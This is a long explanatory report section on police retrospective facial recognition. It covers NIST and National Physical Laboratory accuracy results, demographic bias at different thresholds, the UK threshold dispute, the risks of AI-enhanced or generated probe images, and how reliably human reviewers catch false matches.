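NIST also runs a continuing test of searches in very large galleries. It is the test suppliers quote most often, but it uses still photographs, and its headline figures come from mugshots. In April 2025 the best error rate in a gallery of 12 million mugshots was 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. Like the National Physical Laboratory's near-perfect result, this figure comes from searches with clear pictures. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), NIST attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent photographs of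 cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and expects accuracy to decline under other conditions.

The test does include some lower-quality images. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a supplier's summary of NIST's results from March 2023, gives the lowest miss rate for each type of probe in a gallery of 1.6 million. At the threshold used in the last column, 0.3% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery wrongly returned a match.

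| Probe image | Right person not ranked first | Right person missed with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Cheap webcam | 0.54% | 0.65% |
| Immigration kiosk | 3.87% | 4.77% |
| Profile (side view) | 5.17% | 5.89% |

The webcam pictures, which are small, heavily compressed and often low in contrast, raised the rate of errors about sevenfold. The kiosk pictures raised it nearly fiftyfold. At the kiosk, the camera sits above a touchscreen and travellers look down at the screen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees. Some pictures are underexposed because of ceiling lights, and some cut off part of the face. A ceiling camera in a shop sees customers from a similar angle. (The comparison isn't exact, since the kiosk gallery held visa photographs and the others mostly mugshots.)

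When NIST applied a score threshold, the best algorithm's miss rate rose only a little, but others' rose a lot. Neurotechnology's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 5.1% of kiosk searches without the threshold, and missed the right person in 24.1% with it. In at least 19% of searches, it therefore ranked the right person first but with a score below the threshold. An earlier edition of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, from 2019, also reports that with some images the right person often ranks first, but the scores are too weak to separate true matches from false ones. Police who search without a threshold get these correct matches, mixed with strangers who score about as high.

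The newest results show smaller differences between vendors, which by August 2026 were competing on scale, side views and performance in realistic conditions, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*. A month later, a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose in the rankings, according to Singal (2026) in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*.

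*Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a set of slides for a NIST conference, compares the ten best algorithms of the previous three years with the ten best older ones in NIST's tests. Accuracy on mugshots had barely changed, but errors had fallen by a factor of about 1.3 on kiosk pictures and more than three on faces turned more than 45 degrees. Klare, who works for the supplier ROC, expects rapid improvement to continue on uncontrolled pictures, but pointed out that NIST had no continuing test to measure it. The video evaluation was a separate exercise. A police force that chooses software by its ranking is therefore relying mainly on results from pictures unlike the ones it will submit.

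### Can a quality score screen out bad probes?

Software could in principle prevent some of the errors caused by poor probes by checking each picture first and refusing the bad ones. Face-quality programs give each picture a single score for this purpose. Some predict how good the picture looks to people, while others predict how useful it will be to a face-recognition network.

Developers can estimate how useful a picture is for recognition in several ways. FaceQnet learns from pictures that a recognition network has compared with a good reference picture of the same person, and it treats high similarity as a sign of quality. SER-FIQ needs no such examples. It runs one picture through a recognition network many times, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the embedding changes. If the embedding hardly changes, the picture probably holds enough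 information to identify the face. MagFace trains a network so that better pictures produce longer embeddings.

SER-FIQ, FaceQnet and MagFace all depend on a recognition network to judge image quality. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this circular, because such a network is least reliable on the pictures that need judging. They trained their own filter for Dubai Police on people's judgements instead. It agreed with the human labels for 96.7% of test pictures, compared with 92.0% for SER-FIQ, 80.0% for FaceQnet and 12.2% for MagFace.

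That ranking deserves little weight. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 90 pictures. The labels recorded whether the face was fully visible and close to the camera. The Dubai filter was built to detect this, but the other programs predict something else. An 88% error rate on a choice between two options is also far worse than guessing, which suggests a badly set cut-off rather than a useless score.

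A face image can also look bad to people and still be usable for recognition. For *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 5,004 faces from surveillance cameras and had 100 volunteers rate them for noise, sharpness, colour, contrast, faithfulness to a real face and overall quality. They note that modern networks tolerate many defects that people dislike, so scores for appearance often disagree with scores for usefulness in recognition. A pleasant-looking image can also be less useful, because some cameras automatically enhance faces in poor light, which can make them look less like the person.

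Their collection leaves out faces smaller than 96 × 96 pixels and those turned more than 60 degrees away. These limits are reasonable for a study of visible defects, but they exclude most of the faces an ordinary shop camera records, which Herrmann put at well under 40 pixels wide. A program that performs well on the collection may be of little use on the worst probes.

Better recognition software makes an old quality cut-off too strict. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency show that a poor score does not always lead to a failed match. A force that refused every low-scoring probe would lose some leads that its software could have found. Warning the operator instead would lose fewer leads, provided that the operator takes notice. For images on which every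 leading algorithm fails, Klare argues that the best one can hope for in many cases is to flag and reject them.

The effect of screening also depends on the rule that follows it. In Pangelinan and colleagues' experiment, refusing every 14-pixel probe would have lost almost no correct identifications under the fixed threshold, which identified at most 1.7% of the men in those probes. Under the agreement rule, it would have lost correct identifications for more than a quarter of them. With an adjusted threshold or an unfiltered candidate list, it would have prevented many false identifications but also lost many correct ones.

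A quality score cannot show whether the person in the picture is in the gallery, so a sharp still of a thief with no record passes every quality check. The sharpness may also make the wrong candidate at the top of the list more convincing, because a clear probe shows a resemblance that blur would hide.

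## Are some people more likely than others to be wrongly listed?

The National Physical Laboratory's October 2025 evaluation found that, at some thresholds, the software that searches Britain's Police National Database returns false candidates far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. Without a threshold, the near-perfect accuracy described earlier held for every group. The differences appeared when the testers applied thresholds and searched for people who were not in the gallery.

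The test pictures showed 401 volunteers from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The gallery held photographs of the volunteers and about 180,000 "filler" images, which were real custody photographs of other people, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The testers ran 3,513 mated searches, in which the gallery included the volunteer's own photograph, and 3,914 non-mated searches, in which it did not.

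| Person in the probe image | False positive rate at 0.80 | False positive rate at 0.70 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 11.6% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 43.7% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 51.0% | 86.9% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
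| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |

The size of the gap depends on the threshold. At 0.80, the rate for Black people is more than a hundred times the rate for white people, but at 0.70 it is about four times as high. The larger ratio is very uncertain, because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) as large as the rate itself. The rate for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, though even 5% would be far above the rate for white women.

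The stricter threshold of 0.90 removed the difference in false positives between groups, since no group had any, but the software then missed about 2% of the Asian people and 13% of the Black people who were in the gallery.

None of these figures comes from a search with a CCTV still. The test faces were in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

### Who is harmed by a false match?

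A false match usually harms someone other than the person in the footage. Suppose the perfume thief is a Black woman with no custody photograph. Any candidate the search returns is then the wrong person, most likely another Black woman, because false candidates mostly belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. That woman may become a suspect even if she has never been near the shop.

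A miss usually benefits the thief, but police also use these searches to identify missing or dead people, for whom a miss can be more harmful than a false match. An innocent person in the footage is at risk if an identity switch puts their face in the probe image. When an officer photographs someone in the street and runs a search immediately, a false match can also harm the person photographed.

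The risk to people in the gallery depends partly on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, the National Physical Laboratory found that white men were 4% of the top-ranked false candidates and Black women 37%. It then recalculated the results to match police arrest figures, in which white men made up about 69% of arrests in the three ethnic groups and Black women about 1%. White men's share of the false candidates rose to 29%, and Black women's fell to 9%, which was still about nine times their share of arrests. The choice of probe images can therefore affect who is wrongly listed more than the algorithm does.

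### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the chiefs' national council ordered a higher threshold, but the decision was reversed a month later after forces complained. The council's documents show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. At the recent rate of about 25,000 searches a month, that would leave roughly 10,000 more each month without a possible match.

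The forces argued that they were losing investigative leads and that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The documents also acknowledge that the change had significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) defends the system by pointing to the two human checks on every possible match, and says that police have reissued their guidance. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

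Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and added that false matches waste police time. The APCC (2025), which represents police and crime commissioners, said that the absence of known harm to any individual was "more by luck than design". Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

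The fall from 56% to 14% includes both correct and false leads, so it does not settle the argument. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches with sharp pictures, but it removed three-quarters of all results in police searches. Either most of the removed results were false, or correct matches from real crime footage score much lower than those from good photographs, and probably both are true. To find out, police would have to trace a sample of the removed results and count how many were correct.

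The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office's summary says that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of mated searches, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the National Physical Laboratory's results. In those results, 2.7% of all non-mated searches returned someone at a threshold of 0.80, and the rate was higher at lower thresholds. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a supplier's article on the police inspectorate's findings, reports that 74% of retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 produced a possible match. This also suggests that the threshold is not strict, although the figure may include searches of other databases.

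### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the supplier Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and largely the same gallery. On Idemia's own scale, the lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group.

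The testers had to lower the threshold to look for differences in false positives. At a threshold of 2,010, 5% of non-mated searches returned someone. The rate was 6.6% for Black people, 6.3% for Asian people and 3.5% for white people, and 9.1% for Black women. The differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them, but a test with 401 volunteers can easily miss a moderate difference. Still, the rate for Black people was less than twice the rate for white people, which is a great improvement on the old algorithm.

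The error-free range may disappear in real searches, which use blurred probes and a national gallery about a hundred times larger. If the two ranges of scores overlap, the groups may again differ. In a second *Summary* (2025), the Home Office promises to monitor the new service in use and change its settings if necessary.

The Home Office had planned an operational test for early 2026 and expected the algorithm to enter service that year. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces could roll out a new retrospective algorithm from 2027. It describes the algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias", but does not name it or give results from an operational test. "Without bias" is a stronger claim than the laboratory test supports, at least for CCTV stills. According to Bot Mutiny, police inspectors reported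 that month that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

### Why the groups differ

Tests outside Britain also find differences between groups. In NIST's tests, these are much larger for false positives than for misses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, for the ten best systems as of March 2025, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. These rates come from comparisons of two good photographs, not from searches with surveillance images.

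The most extreme figure is a false match rate 358 times higher for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Ratios between such small groups are noisy. Photographs from different countries may also differ in camera or lighting, and two photographs of one person filed under different names count as a false match. Klare, the supplier's scientist, told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. Klare has a commercial interest, but the gap between this estimate and NIST's figures shows how much the results depend on the method of measurement.

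One cause is the training data. In an influential early collection of faces from news stories, 77.5% of the pictures were of men. A network trained on few pictures of Black women may not learn what distinguishes one from another, so it may give different women similar embeddings. Algorithms developed in East Asia do better on East Asian faces than on white ones, while Western algorithms do better on white faces, which suggests that training data matter.

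Training on equal numbers of faces from each group may not remove the bias. One collection built to hold equal numbers of Asian, Indian, African and white faces shows the Asian and Indian faces at a larger size. Bhatta and colleagues also cite studies in which balanced training data did not produce equal accuracy across groups. Other studies they cite attribute differences in accuracy between men and women to hairstyles, make-up and face shape.

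Exposure is another possible cause. A camera usually sets its exposure for the whole scene. If a dark-skinned person stands in front of a bright shop window, the camera may record the face in a narrow range of dark tones, and compression can then remove much of the shading that shows the shape of the nose and cheeks. Different people's faces may look more alike without this shading. But exposure cannot fully explain the British results, because at a threshold of 0.80 the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

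The risk of being wrongly listed also depends on how many images of each group the gallery holds. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million within group A and ten in a million within group B. If the gallery holds a million images of each group, a search for someone in group A returns one false candidate on average and a search for someone in group B returns ten. If the gallery instead holds ten million images of group A and a million of group B, both searches return ten on average.

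The National Physical Laboratory largely removed this effect by using equal numbers of filler images for each group. If the real database reflects arrests, it holds far more white men than Black women, so the gap between searches for the two groups may be smaller than in the test. But people can be wrongly listed only if their custody photograph is on file, and this is probably true of a larger share of Black people than of the population as a whole. Black people made up about 10% of the arrests in the Laboratory's figures and 4% of the population of England and Wales.

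The gallery may also help explain why the false positive rate was lower for older people. At 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 to 76, whereas in NIST's tests the rate was higher for people over 65 than for young adults. Only about a quarter of the filler images showed people over 40, and their ages were spread over more than three decades, so an older volunteer had fewer potential lookalikes of a similar age.

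### Does poor image quality widen the gaps?

Blur and low resolution clearly widen the gap between women and men, but have much less effect on the gap between Black and white people. Bhatta and colleagues, from Notre Dame and Florida Tech, tested this in 2023 with mugshots of African-American and white people and three networks, including ArcFace and AdaFace. Each person's newest photograph was the probe, and an older one was in the gallery. An error meant that the software ranked a stranger above the right person. (They call this a false positive identification, but the searches were mated, so it is not the false positive rate used elsewhere in this section.)

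Such errors were very rare with sharp pictures, so the researchers measured how much higher correct matches scored than the closest strangers. Their measure, *d′*, is the difference between the two average scores divided by their typical spread. With 2,797 people from each group, the ArcFace network gave these results.

| Group | *d′* with sharp pictures |
|---|---|
| African-American men | 9.55 |
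| White men | 8.43 |
| White women | 6.84 |
| African-American women | 6.82 |

Blurring or shrinking the probe images lowered the scores of correct matches. The gap between those scores and strangers' scores was already smaller for women than for men, so strangers outscored the right person after less degradation. At the strongest blur, the ArcFace network ranked a stranger first in over 1% of searches for women of either race. With images reduced to 28 × 28 pixels, it did so in more than 10%.

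This result may not apply to non-mated searches. The group's larger 2026 experiment included them, but only for Black men, so it cannot show differences between demographic groups. Neither experiment tested underexposure, the defect most likely to affect people with dark skin.

The Federation of American Scientists reports some evidence that differences between demographic groups grow as recognition becomes harder. These differences are hard to measure in real surveillance footage because researchers have no large collection of such images labeled with each person's identity and demographic group.

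## Can enhancing an image make the identification more reliable?

Enhancement can help a face search when it brings out detail that the camera recorded. If the recording lacks the detail, software can only fill the gap with features learned from other people's faces, and the result may look less like the suspect than the blurred original. Some experiments have found more correct matches after this kind of restoration, but everyone searched for was in the gallery, so the experiments did not measure how often a restored face matches a stranger when the right person is missing.

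### Adjusting one frame and combining several

Suppose the station camera recorded the perfume thief's face in deep shadow. An officer can brighten the still, raise its contrast and crop out the other passengers without adding anything from another picture. Ordinary enlargement also uses only the recorded pixels. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have brightnesses of 100 and 140, the software can insert a pixel between them with the average, 120. The enlarged face is smoother but has no new detail. Resch's guide for defence lawyers, *When AI Invents the Pixels*, points out that forensic analysts can document and repeat such calculations.

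Combining several frames can recover detail that is invisible in any one of them. Suppose the thief's cheek has a dark spot (brightness 40) beside a bright one (200), on skin of brightness 120. If one camera pixel covers both spots, it records their average, 120, which is indistinguishable from the skin. In the next frame, the face has moved by half a pixel. One pixel now covers the dark spot and some skin and records 80, while its neighbour covers the bright spot and some skin and records 160. Given the exact distance the face moved, software can detect the spots by combining the two frames.

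Averaging aligned frames also reduces random speckle, by about half with four frames and three-quarters with 16. But the frames are hard to align when the thief's head turns, and compression may already have erased the small differences between them.

Some newer methods combine this approach with generation. *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) pools identity features from several surveillance images, then uses them to guide a network that generates a sharper face. Some of the fine detail in that face may come from the network rather than the recording.

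### Why a restored face is a guess

Super-resolution software turns a small picture into a larger, more detailed one. Face-restoration software also tries to remove blur, noise and compression damage. Neither task has a single right answer, because many different faces can produce the same poor image. For example, if shrinking a picture replaces each square of four pixels with one pixel of their average brightness, different sets of four pixels can produce the same single pixel.

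| What the square shows | Four original pixels | Pixel after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth skin | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 120 |
| A small mole | 30, 150, 150, 150 | 120 |
| The edge of a crease | 60, 180, 60, 180 | 120 |

On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, about 11 million combinations of four pixel values average exactly 120. Most would look like noise in a face, but many faces with different moles, creases and eyelids still shrink to the same image. The ambiguity is far greater when a face shrinks from 112 × 112 pixels to 14 × 14, because each remaining pixel replaces 64 original ones.

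Researchers at Duke University demonstrated this ambiguity in 2020 with a program called PULSE. Given a low-resolution picture, it searched the faces a generative network could produce to find one that would match the picture when shrunk. When a user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. This face met the program's criterion because it shrank to roughly the same pixels.

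Later programs stay closer to the input but still rely on other faces. CodeFormer (2022) rebuilds a face from a learned collection of high-quality facial details, and the operator can set how closely it follows the input. Diffusion models generate a picture by removing noise in steps, guided by the poor image. *HDRFace* (2026), which describes one restoration method, acknowledges that the true face is ambiguous once the input has lost identifying details. In its failure cases, the method could invent or over-sharpen fringes, eye corners, teeth and earrings.

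A realistic picture can also be less accurate than a blurred one. Suppose a missing pixel is equally likely to have a value of 40 or 200. A program that outputs the average, 120, is always wrong by 80. A program trained to produce sharp pictures outputs 40 or 200, so it is exactly right half the time and wrong by 160 the other half. Engineers usually measure squared error, which averages 6,400 for the blurred output and 12,800 for the sharp one. Resch cites a 2024 proof of a similar trade-off, in which perfectly realistic output at least doubles the uncertainty inherent in the task.

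Generative enhancement can replace blur, which at least shows that detail is missing, with clear but false detail. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (2026) found that a diffusion model turned the first digit of the number plate 132086 into a clean 9, while a non-generative program left a blur that a later check could reject. In September 2026, Auckland police used AI on a blurry photograph of a recovered bass guitar. The tool put the logo of Squier, a budget brand, on a $4,299 Fender, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026). Guitar players noticed the error at once, but few people could tell that AI had changed a stranger's nose.

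### From 29.1% to 84.5%

Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) report the most striking gain in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, a study with Dubai Police. They took two photographs of each of 3,000 people from Labelled Faces in the Wild, a collection of web pictures mostly of public figures. They damaged one photograph in seven ways and restored each version with Flux.1 Kontext, an image-editing diffusion model instructed to preserve the person's identity. ArcFace then compared the result with the other photograph. Including the undamaged version, there were 24,000 matching attempts.

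| Damage to the picture | Recognised before restoration | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Colour clipping | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| Photographed from a screen | 33.3% | 95.2% |
| Motion blur | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| Random black and white pixels | 9.5% | 81.0% |
| Gaussian (even) blur | 4.8% | 90.5% |
| Repeated JPEG compression | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 0.0% | 71.4% |

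The overall accuracy rose from 29.1% to 84.5%. The second figure includes the undamaged pictures, and without them it is 82.3%. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/21 (85.7% is 18/21, for instance). That would be very unlikely with 3,000 people, so the breakdown may come from a much smaller sample.

Ugail and colleagues also used the same threshold before and after restoration. In Pangelinan and colleagues' experiment, lowering the threshold recovered most of the matches lost to blur but also produced some false ones. Ugail and colleagues did not test whether restoration works better than this simpler change.

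A larger omission is that the study describes no searches for people missing from the gallery. After restoration, 98.1% of accepted matches were correct, but everyone in the test had a matching photograph. Suppose restoration raises the share of searches accepted from 21% to 82% for people in the gallery, roughly as it did for the damaged pictures. Suppose it also raises the share for people not in the gallery from 0.1% to 5%, a figure invented for illustration. If 100 of 1,000 suspects are in the gallery, police would get 21 correct matches and about one false match without restoration, and 82 correct matches and 45 false ones with it. They would identify nearly four times as many suspects, but more than a third of their matches would be wrong.

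The damage was also artificial, with one type at a time, and Ugail and colleagues acknowledge that combined defects can interact unpredictably.

### Smaller gains on real CCTV

Improvements have been much smaller in tests with real surveillance pictures. Das, Yadav and colleagues (*CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, 2026) recorded people indoors with a ceiling-type CCTV camera and separately took good photographs of them. Without enhancement, their face-recognition network matched 62.6% of the test pictures to the right person. Two ready-made restoration programs raised this to between 64% and 65%, while CodeFormer lowered it to 57.7% and another program to 59.5%.

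Further training on artificially damaged photographs helped all four programs, and the best reached 70.1%. That score may be too high for strangers' faces, because the programs may have been tested on people they had trained on. Das and colleagues say they kept the two groups separate, but the training pictures fill 223 folders and the whole collection has only 223 people. Training on the real CCTV pictures mostly lowered the scores, which ranged from 3.2% to 62.8%. These pictures did not line up with the good photographs, so the programs had no exact target to learn from.

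This test always accepted the closest match in the gallery, however weak, and Das and colleagues left false acceptance rates to future work. They still call enhancement a necessary step, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that two of the four ready-made programs made the results worse.

Police might identify people more accurately by restoring only the pictures that need it. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested this with digital line-ups of the right person and five lookalikes. They used one program to turn faces towards the camera and then CodeFormer to sharpen them. Processing every line-up cut ArcFace's accuracy from 89.5% to 77.8%. They report 92.8% accuracy after processing only the line-ups that a separate program flagged as likely to fail.

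Their detailed counts suggest a smaller benefit. Among 48,965 test cases, the program correctly predicted 3,178 failures, and restoration fixed 221 of them. Restoration also spoiled 31 correct line-ups, so the net gain was about 0.4 percentage points. The reported 92.8% is close to what restoring every failed line-up would achieve, but an investigator can't know which line-ups failed.

### Can software preserve identity?

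Researchers call it identity drift when restoration makes a face look like somebody else. Visual quality is a poor guide to whether this has happened. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that better image-quality scores can come with a distorted identity and worse recognition. Yet evaluations of restored faces still focus mainly on quality, according to *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026).

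The problem is most extreme when software has to invent half a face. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini pictures of 91 US senators in medical masks and asked them to generate the faces beneath. Real photographs of the same person had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.71, and photographs of different people averaged 0.04. The generated faces averaged 0.41 and 0.37 against the senators' official portraits. At a threshold that wrongly accepts one in a million pairs of different people, 52.3% of the generated faces failed to match the right senator, compared with about 0.005% of pairs of real photographs of the same person.

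The same request also produced different faces. When Cooper and Farid generated 100 ChatGPT versions from one masked photograph, their similarity to the senator ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 and averaged 0.42. By their figures, the one-in-a-million threshold is also about 0.42, so a match would depend largely on which version an investigator got. Searching with many versions would increase the chance of finding the right person, but also the chance of matching a stranger.

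Several new methods are designed to limit drift. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) starts the generative process from a cleaned-up copy of the surveillance image instead of pure noise, which narrows the range of possible faces. *FlowID* (2026) removes injuries from forensic photographs so that relatives can recognise the person. It preserved identity better than the methods it was compared with, including Kontext, which is apparently the model family that Ugail and colleagues used.

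Another approach is to restore the face using other photographs of the same person. *IConFace* (2026) preserved 160 of 167 distinctive facial traits, such as moles, with this method. It works well for a family album, but police searching for an unknown thief have no such photographs. If they used pictures of someone they suspected, the restored face could take on that person's features, so its resemblance to the suspect would not be evidence that they are the same person.

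### Pasted lips and celebrity lookalikes

Police were altering probe images before generative AI became widely available. In April 2017 a camera at a New York pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. His face was pixelated and partly hidden, and a search returned no useful match. A detective thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with a clear photograph of Harrelson. They chose a man from the new candidate list and later arrested him for petty theft. The method was unsound whether or not he was guilty, because the software had searched for people who resembled Harrelson, and two people can both resemble an actor without looking much like each other.

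The New York police also searched with a basketball player's photograph in an assault case. Their training material described replacing a suspect's open mouth with a male model's lips, inserting another person's open eyes, and mirroring one half of a face to fill in the other. In one case they merged photographs of two people. They also used 3D software that turned a face towards the camera and filled in the hidden parts using average measurements. A similarity score for such an image depends partly on features that do not belong to the suspect.

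At least half a dozen American police departments allowed face recognition searches with artists' sketches. In a 2013 test with a gallery of 10,000 images, a commercial algorithm put the right person among the top 200 for only 4.1% to 6.7% of sketches. The New York police eventually concluded that sketches do not work.

The guidance has since become more specific, and a 2024 technical standard covers image processing for face searches. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) warns that generative tools can add strangers with high scores to the results or remove the right person. In one example, a search with the original CCTV image returned the right man with a low score, but a search with the restored version did not return him.

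NIST does not rule out these tools, but it advises extreme caution and says that examiners must compare any candidate with the original image. That comparison should expose some bad matches, but the candidates have already been chosen using the restored face. If the original is too blurred to exclude a lookalike, the comparison offers little protection. NIST knew of no research on how widely investigators use generative tools with face recognition.

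### Enhanced video in court

The leading American ruling on AI-enhanced video is *State v. Puloka*, from a trial court in Washington state in March 2024. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges, and a bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. The defence wanted to show the jury a version enhanced with Topaz Video AI.

The defence's expert was a film-maker with no forensic training, who did not know what videos the developers had used to train the software. The prosecution's expert testified that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the software had generated at least 15 of every 16. The process had also removed some of the recorded information. Topaz Labs, the software's maker, strongly advises against using its AI for forensic or legal purposes.

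The court applied the *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted by the relevant specialists. It decided that the relevant specialists were forensic video analysts, not film-makers, and that these analysts had not accepted the method. It also found that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and could confuse the jury. The jury convicted Puloka after seeing the original recording and other evidence, but not the enhanced video.

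A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but Resch reports no published US decision approving generative AI enhancement of trial video as of December 2025. The ruling may have little effect on police searches, because it concerned what a jury could see. Officers could use a restored probe image to get a name, then show the court only the original still. Whether a face match is admissible is a separate question.

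### Enhanced pictures and public manhunts

An enhanced image can also cast doubt on a correct identification. After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, a sheriff's office in Utah shared an AI-enhanced version of an FBI picture of the suspect and praised it as much clearer than others. The tool had added a watch and distorted the flag on the man's shirt, FOX 13 reported. The office later added a warning, but the sheriff declined to remove the picture. When police released a mugshot of the man they had arrested, some people doubted that he was the man in the FBI's pictures, because his face did not match an altered version, according to PolitiFact.

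In January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the agent's mask from a video still. The invented face spread online with the name Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that at least two men of that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of public anger: a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

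Cooper and Farid attribute the false identification to the generated image, but NPR could not immediately establish where the name came from. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* reports that people appeared to be running the generated faces through facial recognition and getting false matches. If so, any name they found could be right only by luck, because Grok had largely made up the faces.

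## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch most of the software's false matches when the photographs are good, but they accept more of the closest lookalikes and reject many correct matches. Police rely heavily on this review. The Home Office, for example, defended its biased search software by pointing to the two human checks on every possible match. Most experiments on reviewers have used sharp, well-lit pictures, so the checks probably work less well on CCTV stills than in those experiments.

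### Why strangers' faces are hard to compare

People can recognise a friend in a poor photograph because they have seen that face from many angles and in many kinds of light. A reviewer comparing one still of the perfume thief with one custody photograph has no such experience. The nose may look wider in the still because of the lens or the camera angle, or because the images show two different people.

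The average person gets 20% to 30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces wrong, according to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023). *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) notes that errors can reach 20% even with good digital photographs in which the lighting, pose and expression are similar.

A false candidate is harder still to judge, because the software chose it for its likeness. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) compares two experiments. In a 1999 test, people looking for a face among ten photographs were wrong about 30% of the time. When software picked the lookalikes from over a million passport photographs, students were wrong more than 50% of the time. Each person's passport photographs were also taken years apart, which makes the right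 person harder to find, but ageing cannot explain the many errors on lists that did not include the right person. White and colleagues attribute those errors to closer lookalikes.

Reviewers may be better at recovering a correct match that the software scored too low than at catching a false one. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) explain in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that a miss often has a visible cause that a person can allow for, such as a mask or a poor image. A false match at a strict threshold is more likely to involve two people who look alike.

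### False matches at three security levels

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch the software's mistakes. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality photographs of about 2,100 people, making nearly nine million comparisons in total. For each algorithm, they chose the three highest-scoring pairs of different people at each of three security levels. At the strictest level, between one in a million and one in 100,000 pairs of different people score that high.

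The researchers then showed the pairs to 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. An answer of "not sure" counted as a rejection. The middle figure in the table is calculated from the sensitivity scores that Edakoth and colleagues report.

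| How often two strangers score this high | False matches that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|
| One in 1,000 to one in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| One in 10,000 to one in 100,000 | about 10% |
| One in 100,000 to one in a million | 21% |

The share of false matches that reviewers caught therefore fell from 91.5% to 79%. (The paper's discussion says that detection fell by more than half, but in fact the share that reviewers missed more than doubled.)

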